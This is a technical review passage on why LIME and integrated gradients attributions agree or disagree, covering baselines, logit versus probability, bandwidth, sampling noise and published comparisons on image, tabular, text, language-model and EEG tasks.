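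The number of patches affects LIME more than integrated gradients. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* divides a photograph of a hyena into 50, 100, 150 and 200 patches, using 1,000 altered copies each time. As the number of patches grew, LIME's coefficients became smaller and more alike, because copies with half their patches missing received increasingly similar scores. Integrated gradients scores individual pixels, so changing the patches only changes which pixel scores are added together.

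### Logit or probability

A classifier has at least two outputs to explain for each class, the logit and the probability. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on probabilities, while Sarpong and Commey define attribution for classifiers as explaining the logit. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that the field has no clear convention. In its tests, methods that integrate gradients did better on logits.

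If one method explains a logit and the other a probability, the mismatch is easiest to see in the size of the scores. When the logit rises by 12 between baseline and input, its integrated gradients add up to 12, whereas those of a probability can't add up to more than 1. Rescaling one set of scores doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of a class also depends on the logits of the other classes.

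Suppose a network has two classes, A and B. The first patch raises both logits by 3, and the second patch raises only the logit of A, by 1. The logits are equal at the baseline. The scores for class A are then:

| Output explained | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of A | 0 | 0.23 |

The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the first patch has no effect on the probability. LIME and integrated gradients agree exactly within each row because both outputs are additive across the patches. The two methods rank the patches in opposite orders only when one explains the logit and the other explains the probability.

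The logarithm of the probability is a third option. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports preliminary tests with other gradient methods in which the log probability gave nearly the same maps as the probability. At a single point, the two maps can differ only in scale, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. Integrated gradients combine gradients from points with different values of $p$, so the two sets of scores can differ in more than scale.

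### Bandwidth and ridge penalty

Integrated gradients have no bandwidth to match with LIME's, so researchers can only report LIME's bandwidth and vary it. They must also report how the software measures the distance between masks, because the bandwidth's meaning depends on it. LIME's default for images is 0.25 with cosine distance, while DEEL's explanation library Xplique defaults to 45 with Euclidean distance. According to Xplique's documentation, a bandwidth poorly suited to the input size brings all weights close to 0.

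Tan and colleagues' weight of $e^{-s/\nu^2}$ for $s$ missing patches comes from Euclidean distance. It is a product of one factor per missing patch. Weighting fair coin flips in this way therefore has the same effect as flipping biased coins that keep each patch with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\nu^2}} .$$

Tan and colleagues use this to define GLIME-Binomial, a version of LIME that draws its masks with the biased coins and gives them all equal weight. It also gives a simple formula for the limit coefficients without the penalty. Since the coins are independent, the coefficient of patch $j$ is the average effect of adding it when each other patch is present with probability $p$. For the product of five inputs, that is $p^4$:

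| Bandwidth with Euclidean distance | Probability of keeping a patch | LIME's coefficient for each of five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Integrated gradients give 0.2. At the nominal bandwidth of 0.25, LIME's limit is five times as large with Euclidean distance, and about a third as large with cosine distance and 60 patches. With a Euclidean bandwidth of about 1.19, the two methods would agree exactly on this function. A researcher therefore learns little by tuning the bandwidth until the methods agree, so it is better to choose it before looking at the integrated gradients.

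The ridge penalty hardly matters with cosine weights, but with Tan and colleagues' much smaller weights it shrinks the coefficients nearly to zero. Their measurements show the symptom, since the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the output with 2,048 copies and a bandwidth of 0.25 or 0.5. A ranking of coefficients this small depends heavily on which masks were sampled. The remedy is to refit with the penalty at zero and check whether the coefficients grow.

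Tan and colleagues recommend GLIME-Binomial because it avoids tiny weights and needs far fewer copies. At bandwidth 0.25, they report a Jaccard index between runs of 0.95 with 128 copies and 0.998 with 1,024. But at that setting, their formula removes each patch from only about one in nine million copies. If the software follows the formula, more than 99% of runs with 1,024 copies of a 60-patch picture would contain only the intact picture, so they would agree trivially. At bandwidth 0.5, where masks do remove patches, the index was 0.60 with 128 copies and 0.77 with 1,024.

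### Number of copies and number of steps

LIME's random error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of perturbed copies of the input, so using four times as many copies should halve it. If the difference between LIME and integrated gradients also halves, most of it was sampling noise, but if the difference stays the same, it has another cause.

The default number of copies also varies, from 150 in Xplique to 1,000 in the usual Python version. With 60 patches and a typical misfit of 0.1 in the output, the smaller number roughly triples the random error in each coefficient, to about 0.02. Averaging the coefficients of several runs before the comparison reduces this error, just as drawing more copies does.

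Integrated gradients have no random error, but a Riemann sum with too few steps gives the wrong scores every time. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error when the gradient changes smoothly. With $m$ equal steps, it is

$$\frac{1}{2m}\times\text{the average rate at which the integrand changes along the line}.$$

Twice as many steps therefore halve the bound, and a gradient that changes quickly needs more steps.

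The number of steps needed, $m$, can differ between baselines for the same input. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to language models, used 512 points for 123 of the 128 baselines in one calculation and 2,048 for the other five. The completeness check usually reveals too few steps, but errors can cancel in the sum, so it is also worth doubling $m$ and checking that the separate patch totals remain stable.

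### Checking a comparison in order

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between the methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that they share a baseline, a path, a set of altered inputs and a definition of removing a feature. LIME and integrated gradients can't fully meet this condition, because LIME alters inputs with masks and integrated gradients follows a line. The comparison is meant to test that difference, but the two methods can still use the same baseline, output and grouping.

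They also propose first confirming that both methods explain the same output for the same features, then checking that the baselines and the treatment of absent features match, and then measuring each method's numerical error against a run with a larger budget. A difference should be reported as a disagreement between the methods only if it remains after all these checks.

Replacing the network with a linear function, $\sum_u w_ux_u$ with random coefficients $w_u$, makes the first two checks easy. The rest of the code stays unchanged. Both methods should then return the same patch scores at any bandwidth, apart from slight shrinkage by the penalty. A larger difference suggests a problem with the baseline, the grouping or the scale, or an excessive penalty.

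The test function has no softmax, so the test cannot detect a mix-up between logits and probabilities, which needs a separate check on the network itself. It also cannot detect too few steps or an unusual bandwidth, because neither affects the scores of a linear function. Checking for those requires varying the settings on the real network, starting with the numbers of steps and copies. Once changing these numbers no longer changes the scores, any remaining effect of the bandwidth comes from interactions between patches.

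## How close are the two on trained networks?

Garreau and Mardaoui tested their linearisation argument on seven image networks. LIME and integrated gradients picked almost the same superpixels on the simplest network, but shared only about half of their top five on the largest. Other researchers have measured agreement between explanation methods on tabular data, text and brain signals, though few have compared LIME and integrated gradients directly.

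### Seven image networks

Garreau and Mardaoui used 1,000 test pictures each from CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories) and the 2017 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC). For each picture, they ran LIME on the network's most likely class and listed the five and the ten superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. They then computed integrated gradients with 20 steps, summed them within each superpixel, and again listed the top five and top ten.

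The researchers ran LIME with its default settings, except on CIFAR-10, where they lowered the kernel size of the quickshift algorithm to 1. They say they did this to get wider superpixels, although a smaller kernel normally produces more and smaller ones. They do not report how many superpixels the CIFAR-10 images had.

The simplest CIFAR-10 network had one hidden layer. The other three followed the VGG design, which stacks convolutional blocks, and had one, two and three blocks. The three ImageNet networks were standard pretrained models.

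| Network | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy | Jaccard, top 5 | Shared of 5 | Jaccard, top 10 | Shared of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 1 | 330,000 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 1 block | 4 | 1 million | 0.67 | 0.81 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 2 blocks | 8 | 600,000 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 4.3 | 0.81 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 3 blocks | 12 | 550,000 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 8.6 |
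| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 88 | 3.5 million | 0.90 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.54 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 121 | 8.0 million | 0.92 | 0.42 | 3.0 | 0.44 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 159 | 23.9 million | 0.94 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 0.36 | 5.3 |

The "shared" columns are a conversion, not part of the original results. If two lists of length $k$ have $s$ items in common, their Jaccard index is $J=s/(2k-s)$, so

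$$s=\frac{2kJ}{1+J}.$$

For Inception-v3, $J=0.35$ corresponds to $3.5/1.35\approx2.6$ shared superpixels out of five. Garreau and Mardaoui say that a third of the superpixels are common to both methods, which is correct as a share of the two lists combined. The shared superpixels make up a little over half of LIME's list alone. The true average overlap may be slightly lower than 2.6, because $s$ is a concave function of $J$ and the published figures are averages of $J$.

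### What the experiment compared

Garreau and Mardaoui started integrated gradients from LIME's replacement image, the picture with each patch replaced by its average color, so both methods used the same baseline. Their results don't show how close the scores would be to LIME's if integrated gradients started from a black image.

The averaged picture also changes what a patch total measures. Within each patch and colour channel, the differences $x_u-x'_u$ add up to zero. If $\bar g$ is the mean over the patch of the path-averaged gradients $g_u$, subtracting it from each of them therefore leaves the total unchanged:

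$$\mathrm{IG}(J_j)=\sum_{u\in J_j}g_u(x_u-x'_u)=\sum_{u\in J_j}(g_u-\bar g)(x_u-x'_u).$$

For colour pictures this holds in each channel separately. A patch gets a large total only if the gradient varies with the pixel values inside it. An evenly coloured patch scores zero with both methods, however much its colour affects the network's output. The experiment therefore tests whether the methods agree about the texture and edges inside patches.

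### Agreement by chance

Even random lists overlap. With 60 superpixels, the average number on ImageNet, two random lists of five have an average index of about 0.05. For lists of ten, Garreau and Mardaoui give 0.06, but the correct value is about 0.095. Two such lists share $10\times10/60\approx1.7$ items on average, and sharing two items gives an index of 2/18, or 0.11.

With the correction, Inception-v3's top-ten index of 0.36 is almost four times the chance level instead of six times. If we rescale the index so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, Inception-v3 gets 0.32 for the top five and 0.29 for the top ten, and DenseNet121 gets 0.39 and 0.38. Their slightly higher raw index for the top ten therefore comes from chance. MobileNetV2 does improve with the longer list, from 0.40 to 0.49.

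A stricter comparison accounts for the lists containing only positive scores. If the two methods agreed on which 30 of the 60 patches were positive but ranked those 30 independently, the expected index would be about 0.10 for the top five and 0.21 for the top ten. The index for Inception-v3 is still well above both values, so the methods agree on more than which patches are positive.

The chance level on CIFAR-10 depends on the number of patches, which is unknown. With 20 patches, it would be 0.15 for lists of five and 0.34 for lists of ten, so the CIFAR-10 indices may not be as far above the ImageNet ones as they look.

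Garreau and Mardaoui also looked at the ImageNet pictures where the lists differed and found that the two methods usually chose superpixels close to each other. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which region mattered, but it is weak evidence for the link between the methods, because any two methods that highlight the main object will choose nearby patches.

### The sizes of the scores

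The same paper says that the actual values of the coefficients are "quite different" but gives no figures for the difference. The Jaccard indices therefore show only that integrated gradients can often find the superpixels that LIME would highlight, not that a patch total can replace a LIME coefficient as an estimate of how much a patch contributed.

One theoretical reason to expect this is that LIME, at its default bandwidth, gives much lower scores than integrated gradients to patches that matter only in combination. For a product of five inputs, each input gets about 0.07 from LIME and 0.2 from integrated gradients. If a network has many such combinations, LIME's scores can be several times smaller even though both methods rank the same patches highest.

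Numerical error may add to the difference. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 steps for every network and did not report whether the scores added up to the change in output. Inception-v3's output can rise over a short part of the path from the baseline to the picture and then stay nearly flat, so only a few of 20 evenly spaced points would fall where it rises.

### Is complexity the reason?

Agreement falls from the top of the table to the bottom. Garreau and Mardaoui suggest that the link weakens when models become too complex, which is plausible because linearising a more strongly curved function leaves a larger residual. But they did not design their experiment to isolate complexity, and the seven networks differ in many ways.

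Parameter count does not explain the differences in agreement well on CIFAR-10. From the one-block to the three-block VGG network, the number of parameters falls from 1 million to 550,000, and agreement falls as well. Depth fits better, because every deeper network has a lower top-five index. But the effect per layer is very uneven, since the index falls by 0.10 from 4 to 12 layers and by 0.01 from 88 to 121. If the index varies by about 0.2 from picture to picture, an average over 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.006, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.42 could be noise.

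Accuracy rises with depth in both halves of the table. The largest drop in agreement on CIFAR-10, from 0.99 to 0.81, comes between a network with 35% accuracy and one with 67%. More accurate networks tend to be more confident, which means their softmax is more saturated. The drop could therefore come from the output layer rather than from the depth of the layers before it. Repeating the comparison on logits would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only one set of results per network.

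Accuracy cannot be compared between the two halves of the table either, because the ImageNet figures appear to be top-five accuracies. These count a picture as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Inception-v3's single-guess accuracy is about 78%.

The largest fall in the table, from 0.71 to 0.43, is between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The images go from 3,072 pixel values to 268,203 and the classes from ten to a thousand. There are about 60 superpixels on ImageNet, while the number on CIFAR-10 is unreported. The training methods and network designs also differ, so there is no way to tell how much each change contributed to the fall.

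The network with one hidden layer, trained to 35% accuracy, is probably close to linear between a small picture and its patch averages. Its index of 0.99 is therefore about what the result for linear functions predicts, and it provides little evidence about deep networks.

### How much of the gap is noise?

Two LIME runs on the same picture also produce different lists, so judging whether 0.35 is low requires knowing how closely those runs agree. If their index on Inception-v3 were only 0.4, integrated gradients would be nearly as close to LIME as LIME is to itself. If it were 0.9, most of the disagreement between integrated gradients and LIME would come from a real difference between the methods.

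Garreau and Mardaoui's description of the experiment doesn't report how closely separate LIME runs agree with each other. They refer to the top "average coefficients", which may mean that they averaged several runs, but they don't say how many.

Their results put some limits on the noise. One minus the Jaccard index obeys the triangle inequality, so two LIME lists cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances to a third list. On the one-layer network, LIME's list is on average 0.01 away from that of integrated gradients, which has no randomness. Two LIME runs would therefore be at most 0.02 apart on average, and their mean Jaccard index would be at least 0.98. For the three-block VGG network, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 0.42. For Inception-v3 it gives no useful bound, because $0.65+0.65$ is more than 1.

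The one-layer result does not carry over to the other networks. On a nearly linear network, LIME fits the output closely, so the noise in its coefficients almost disappears. A more nonlinear network moves LIME's limit coefficients away from the integrated gradients and makes individual runs scatter more widely around that limit, and both effects lower agreement.

On ImageNet, the noise probably matters. If 60 coefficients add up to 0.5, they average about 0.008. The standard error is almost as large, at about 0.006 for a default run with a typical misfit of 0.1. The leading patches can still stand out clearly, but the order around tenth place will be partly random. Tan and colleagues found an index of about 0.4 between LIME runs, but they weighted the altered copies very differently and compared lists of 20, so their index can't stand in for the missing figure.

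Noise in LIME lowers its correlation with other methods, and a standard formula gives the upper limit. If two independent LIME runs have a correlation of $R$, a single run can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt R$ with any fixed set of scores. With $R=0.64$, even LIME's exact limit coefficients would have a correlation of only 0.8 with a single run.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which studies how dividing an age variable into ranges changes KernelSHAP and LIME scores, deals with this problem by measuring the noise first. The researchers compare each method with itself on the undivided data, for every pair of random seeds, and call a change large only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these differences. The same procedure would work for LIME and integrated gradients, with only a few more LIME runs per picture.

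LIME also reacts strongly to small changes in the input. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) ran LIME with 5,000 copies on small networks trained on tables of measurements of wine, beans and rice. They then added noise of between 2% and 20% of each feature's standard deviation, ran LIME again, and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average tau was 0.75 for wine and rice and 0.64 for beans. Some of this change in ranking is legitimate, since the input did change. Still, if LIME's ranking changes this much after slight noise, we can't expect it to match any other method's ranking very closely.

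### Vision transformers

The deep networks Garreau and Mardaoui tested were all convolutional networks, whose layers combine neighbouring pixels with small filters. Many image models now use transformers, which divide the picture into patches and use attention to combine information across them. Nobody appears to have repeated the superpixel comparison on a vision transformer.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. They ran 13 explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, on 1,000 ImageNet images with one convolutional network and seven transformers or related designs. They scored each method separately and did not measure how well the methods agree, but one of their tests puts a lower limit on the disagreement.

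In this test, the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest-scoring pixel of its map falls inside a box drawn around the object:

| Network | Type | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard transformer | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| PVT-v2 | Multi-stage transformer | 0.86 | 0.64 |
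| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a grid | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and transformer combined | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On the standard transformer, LIME's peak was inside the box for 87% of pictures, and integrated gradients' peak was for 64%. So for at least 23% of pictures, LIME's peak was inside the box and integrated gradients' was outside. On ResNet-50, that minimum is only 2%. Equal hit rates do not prove that the methods agree, because the boxes are large. A random point lands inside one 61% of the time, and integrated gradients' hit rate was barely higher than that on four of the transformers.

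The comparison disadvantages integrated gradients because it uses the single highest pixel of a grainy map, whereas LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. Summing integrated gradients over superpixels would remove much of the graininess and might bring the methods closer. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values, so the peak of either map could be a strongly negative score.

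They found that slight changes to the picture altered LIME's map more than the integrated gradients map on seven of the eight networks. They also ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, so a method that does well on one design often does less well on another. Garreau and Mardaoui's figures may therefore not hold for transformers.

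### Tables

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, made the best-known measurements of agreement between explanation methods. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. All but one said the numerical values from different methods are not directly comparable. The measures of agreement therefore use only the order and signs of the scores.

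One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants using seven features, such as age and number of earlier offences. The models predicted whether a commercial risk score had rated a defendant high risk. The neural network had four hidden layers and was right 84% of the time, no better than a logistic regression.

Numerical error was small in these comparisons. Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 samples for LIME and 1,500 steps for integrated gradients, after checking that more samples or steps would change the results little. For KernelSHAP, they evaluated all $2^7=128$ combinations of features, which gives exact Shapley values.

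Feature agreement, one of their measures, is the share of the top five features that two methods have in common. It was fairly high on COMPAS, but COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. The measure therefore cannot fall below 0.6 on this dataset, and random lists average 5/7, or about 0.71. The measures that also require features to have the same rank were lower.

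Gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed strongly on every model and measure, as did the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second. A likely reason is that only the first two multiply by each feature's difference from the baseline, which can change both the order and the signs of the scores. Krishna and colleagues do not single out LIME or KernelSHAP as consistently close to integrated gradients or consistently far from it.

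Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features per applicant. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer list of features can be ordered in more ways. They also found similar or stronger disagreement on the neural network compared with the logistic regression, and suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity.

Logistic regression is a useful test because LIME with masks and integrated gradients should rank its features identically. The model is $f(x)=\sigma(b+\sum_u w_ux_u)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing S-shaped function. Let $A_u=w_u(x_u-x'_u)$. At each point on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the partial derivative with respect to $x_u$ is $w_u$ times a positive factor that is the same for every feature, so the integrated gradients are proportional to the $A_u$.

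For LIME, the order of features $j$ and $k$ depends only on masks that keep one of them and remove the other. The outputs to compare are $\sigma(R+A_j)$ and $\sigma(R+A_k)$, where $R$ is the contribution of everything else. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the feature with the larger $A$ gives the larger output for every $R$, and therefore on average at any bandwidth. At large bandwidth, the order by absolute size is also the same. If LIME and integrated gradients rank the features of a logistic regression differently, the cause must be a mismatch in settings or sampling noise, not the complexity of the model.

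Such a mismatch is likely on tables, because the usual version of LIME for tables does not switch features between their input and baseline values. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, for example, LIME's coefficients give the effect of changing a feature by one standard deviation, measured on the training data. Like a plain gradient, these scores do not depend on the feature's difference from the baseline, so they can rank features in the opposite order to integrated gradients even when the function is linear. If Krishna and colleagues used such a version, part of the disagreement between LIME and integrated gradients on their tables comes from how the scores are defined.

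### Text

For text, Krishna and colleagues used AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles on four topics. The classifier, an LSTM network that reads a sentence word by word, was right 91% of the time. They explained its predictions for 7,600 test sentences, using 500 altered copies for LIME and KernelSHAP and 500 steps for integrated gradients. The lists of top features contained 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence.

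LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. Integrated gradients correlated more strongly with the other gradient methods than with either LIME or KernelSHAP. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. This overstates their disagreement, because two random orders of 44 words would match in only about 2% of those positions.

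In theory, KernelSHAP should be closer to integrated gradients than LIME is, because KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both average along the diagonal from baseline to input. On AG News, however, LIME was closer. Sampling noise could be responsible. KernelSHAP was exact on COMPAS, but on AG News it used 500 perturbed copies of a 44-word sentence, or only about 11 per word. Krishna and colleagues found that larger samples changed the scores little, so noise may not fully explain the result.

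Sarpong and Commey summarize these experiments as showing median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. Such a median combines pairs that compute different quantities by design, such as the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, with pairs that should agree closely, so it does not estimate the agreement between LIME and integrated gradients.

Krishna and colleagues ran all six methods on 1,449 photographs with the network ResNet-18, but they didn't compare LIME with integrated gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels while the gradient methods scored single pixels, so they compared methods only within each group. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Adding up the pixel scores within each superpixel, as Garreau and Mardaoui had done the year before, would have made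 LIME and integrated gradients comparable.

The value of 0.90 is also easier to reach with these patches than with LIME's usual superpixels. The patches came from hand-made outlines of the objects in each photograph, so most photographs probably had only a few. Two rankings of three or four patches can differ in far fewer ways than two rankings of many superpixels.

### Language models

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) applied LIME and a form of integrated gradients to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, to test whether a model's written explanation of an answer relies on the same words of the question as the answer itself. For each multiple-choice question, they scored the words by their effect on the answer, then by their effect on each of five sampled explanations, and correlated the two sets of scores.

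LIME and integrated gradients gave quite different results for the same model. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between answer and explanation for the larger model was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. On the easier of two sets of science questions, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.46, respectively.

On ECQA, the two methods picked the same one of the five explanations as most consistent with the answer for about a fifth of the questions, which is what random choice would give. Fine-tuning the models to give explanations that scored well by one method improved their scores by that method but not by the other.

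This test is indirect because it compares rankings of explanations rather than word scores. Each ranking depends on several small differences between correlations, so moderate noise in the word scores could make it random. LIME used 500 altered copies per text, and integrated gradients used only 25 steps. The methods also ran on different software versions of the models, and the larger model's accuracy on ECQA was 71.1% in the LIME runs and 66.5% in the other runs. The two methods were therefore explaining different answers for at least 4.6% of the questions.

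Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture fundamentally different notions of relevance. Their experiment does show that conclusions about a language model can depend on the method used. A direct comparison would correlate the two sets of word scores for the same answer, using the same baseline, and compare the result with the correlation between two LIME runs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores on a much smaller model, a sentiment classifier built on features from a language model.

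### Brain signals

The highest agreement in recent work comes from a study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity on the scalp. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a convolutional network on recordings from 19 electrodes to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people. They then ranked the electrodes by importance with several methods.

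The comparison did not include LIME or KernelSHAP. The most similar method tested was permutation importance, which replaces one electrode's signal with that from another recording and measures the change in output. It alters one feature at a time, as LIME in effect does when its bandwidth is close to zero. Its ranking of the 19 electrodes and that of integrated gradients had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means the two methods disagreed about the order of only about nine of the 171 pairs.

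DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, was much further from the other methods, with values between 0.36 and 0.44. It compared each recording with 40 random training examples, whereas integrated gradients used a zero signal or noise as the baseline, so the different baselines may explain some of the gap.

The value of 0.89 is not comparable with Garreau and Mardaoui's indices, because Šarčević and Frid compared one overall ranking per method. They took absolute values and averaged them over time, recordings, people and five separately trained networks. Averaging over thousands of recordings removes most of the random error, as well as any disagreement that goes in opposite directions on different recordings. Two methods can therefore agree almost perfectly about which electrodes matter in general and still give different explanations of a single recording.

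## Does making a network more linear make the two agree?

Garreau and Mardaoui's seven networks differed in too many ways to show whether linearity makes LIME and integrated gradients agree more. A cleaner test would keep the architecture and data fixed and change only the training. In the study closest to this, a penalty on disagreement made networks more linear and raised agreement, but another technique that also made them more linear barely changed agreement.

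### Training for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to classify correctly and, at the same time, to give similar scores under two explanation methods, $E_1$ and $E_2$. Their loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $p$ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, and $s$ is the Spearman correlation between their rankings by absolute size. The paper prints a plus sign before the bracket, but minimising that loss would reward disagreement, so a minus sign must be intended. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the weight between the two correlations.

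Training by gradient descent requires differentiable explanations, which rules out LIME. The researchers chose the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation. They expected this pair to favour linear networks, because if the gradient never changes, its value at the input equals its average along the line.

They used three tables of data with a yes-or-no outcome and networks with three hidden layers of 100 units each. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.75$, their usual settings, the test accuracies were:

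| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 6 | 7,933 | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 7 | 15,475 | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 7 | 28,855 | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

The drop in accuracy is small in percentage points, but on California Housing it is half of the network's advantage over a linear model. With the Pearson term alone ($\mu=0$), accuracy on that dataset fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

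Schwarzschild and colleagues measured agreement mainly by the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order. Two random orders agree on half of the pairs on average. On California Housing test data, agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56%, barely better than chance, to 79%.

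Explanations could also agree because they have all become uninformative. To check for this, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one of them appeared in a method's top five. With random scores, this would happen over 98% of the time. With the penalty, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on Electricity and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. On California Housing, however, it rose for five of the six methods, including from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP. All the rates were still far below chance.

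### What the study says about LIME and integrated gradients

Schwarzschild and colleagues report that agreement improved for every pair of methods they evaluated, including the pair of LIME and integrated gradients. The appendix shows this pair's results only as heatmap cells, and the text doesn't discuss them.

Their "integrated gradients" are also probably not the usual ones. The paper describes averaging the gradient along the path but doesn't mention multiplying by the feature's difference from the baseline. The junk-feature results also suggest that this step was left out. On the ordinary Bank Marketing network, a junk feature reached the top five in 43.2% of cases for gradient times input, but in 1.1% for the plain gradient and 0.0% for integrated gradients. Multiplication explains the high rate, because it shrinks the score of a useful feature whose value is near the baseline, and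 the feature then ranks below the junk. The usual integrated gradients would have the same problem.

A calculation for linear models makes the 96% hard to explain otherwise. Take two features whose coefficients have absolute sizes in the ratio $r<1$, with independent, normally distributed values of equal spread around the baseline. The gradient always ranks the feature with the larger coefficient first. Its contribution is also the larger one with probability

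$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r .$$

This is 63% if one coefficient is 1.5 times the other, 80% if it is three times, and 94% if it is ten times. To reach 96%, the ratio would have to be about 16. The gradient and the usual integrated gradients would therefore often disagree even on an exactly linear network, while the gradient and the averaged gradient would agree on every pair.

So the reported gains do not measure how much closer LIME came to the version of integrated gradients in the linearisation argument. The code is public as *pear xai* (2023), so someone could rerun the comparison with the multiplication included.

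### Linearity without agreement

To measure linearity, Schwarzschild and colleagues chose three random test points and computed the network's logit at many places on the plane through them. They fitted a linear function to these values and recorded the mean absolute error, then repeated this on ten planes. On Electricity, the error fell as $\lambda$ rose. Plots of the logit on such planes also showed straighter contour lines.

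They then replaced the penalty with weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights towards zero during training. The error on the planes fell by a similar amount, but the agreement measures barely improved. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone does not seem to be enough to produce agreement. They did not investigate why, but several compatible explanations are possible.

The simplest explanation for disagreement is that some methods score on the gradient scale and others on the contribution scale, so their rankings can differ even on an exactly linear network. Weight decay does not remove this difference in scale. In the junk-feature test, LIME and SHAP usually resembled gradient times input more than the plain gradient, which suggests that both score something close to contributions.

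Koenen and Wright (2024) independently support this explanation in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They simulated an outcome that was the sum of two normal variables, the square of a third variable, a binary variable and some noise, and trained a rectified network on 2,000 cases. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave the features with linear effects a score of about 1 in every case, while gradient times input gave scores that varied with the feature's value. One variable had a mean of 2, so its contribution averages 2 when measured from a baseline of zero and 0 when measured from a baseline at the mean.

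On the COMPAS data, Koenen and Wright found that the methods other than plain gradients agreed well on how a single feature's scores varied across defendants, but disagreed on how features ranked within each defendant. This can happen in a linear model, where changing the baseline adds the same constant to a feature's score for everyone. The correlation across people stays at 1, but the order of the features can change for each person. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the disagreement comes from how the methods measure effects, not from differences in quality. Their comparison did not include LIME.

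Scale cannot fully explain the result, because it would also limit the penalty's effect, and the penalty did raise agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME. The penalty may spread the features' effects further apart. Rankings are easier to match when the scores are far apart, so a network can reduce the loss by relying heavily on a few features. By the formula above, this also brings rankings on the two scales closer. Weight decay doesn't encourage this, and it tends to share weight among correlated features. Comparing the ratios between average gradients in the two kinds of network would test this explanation.

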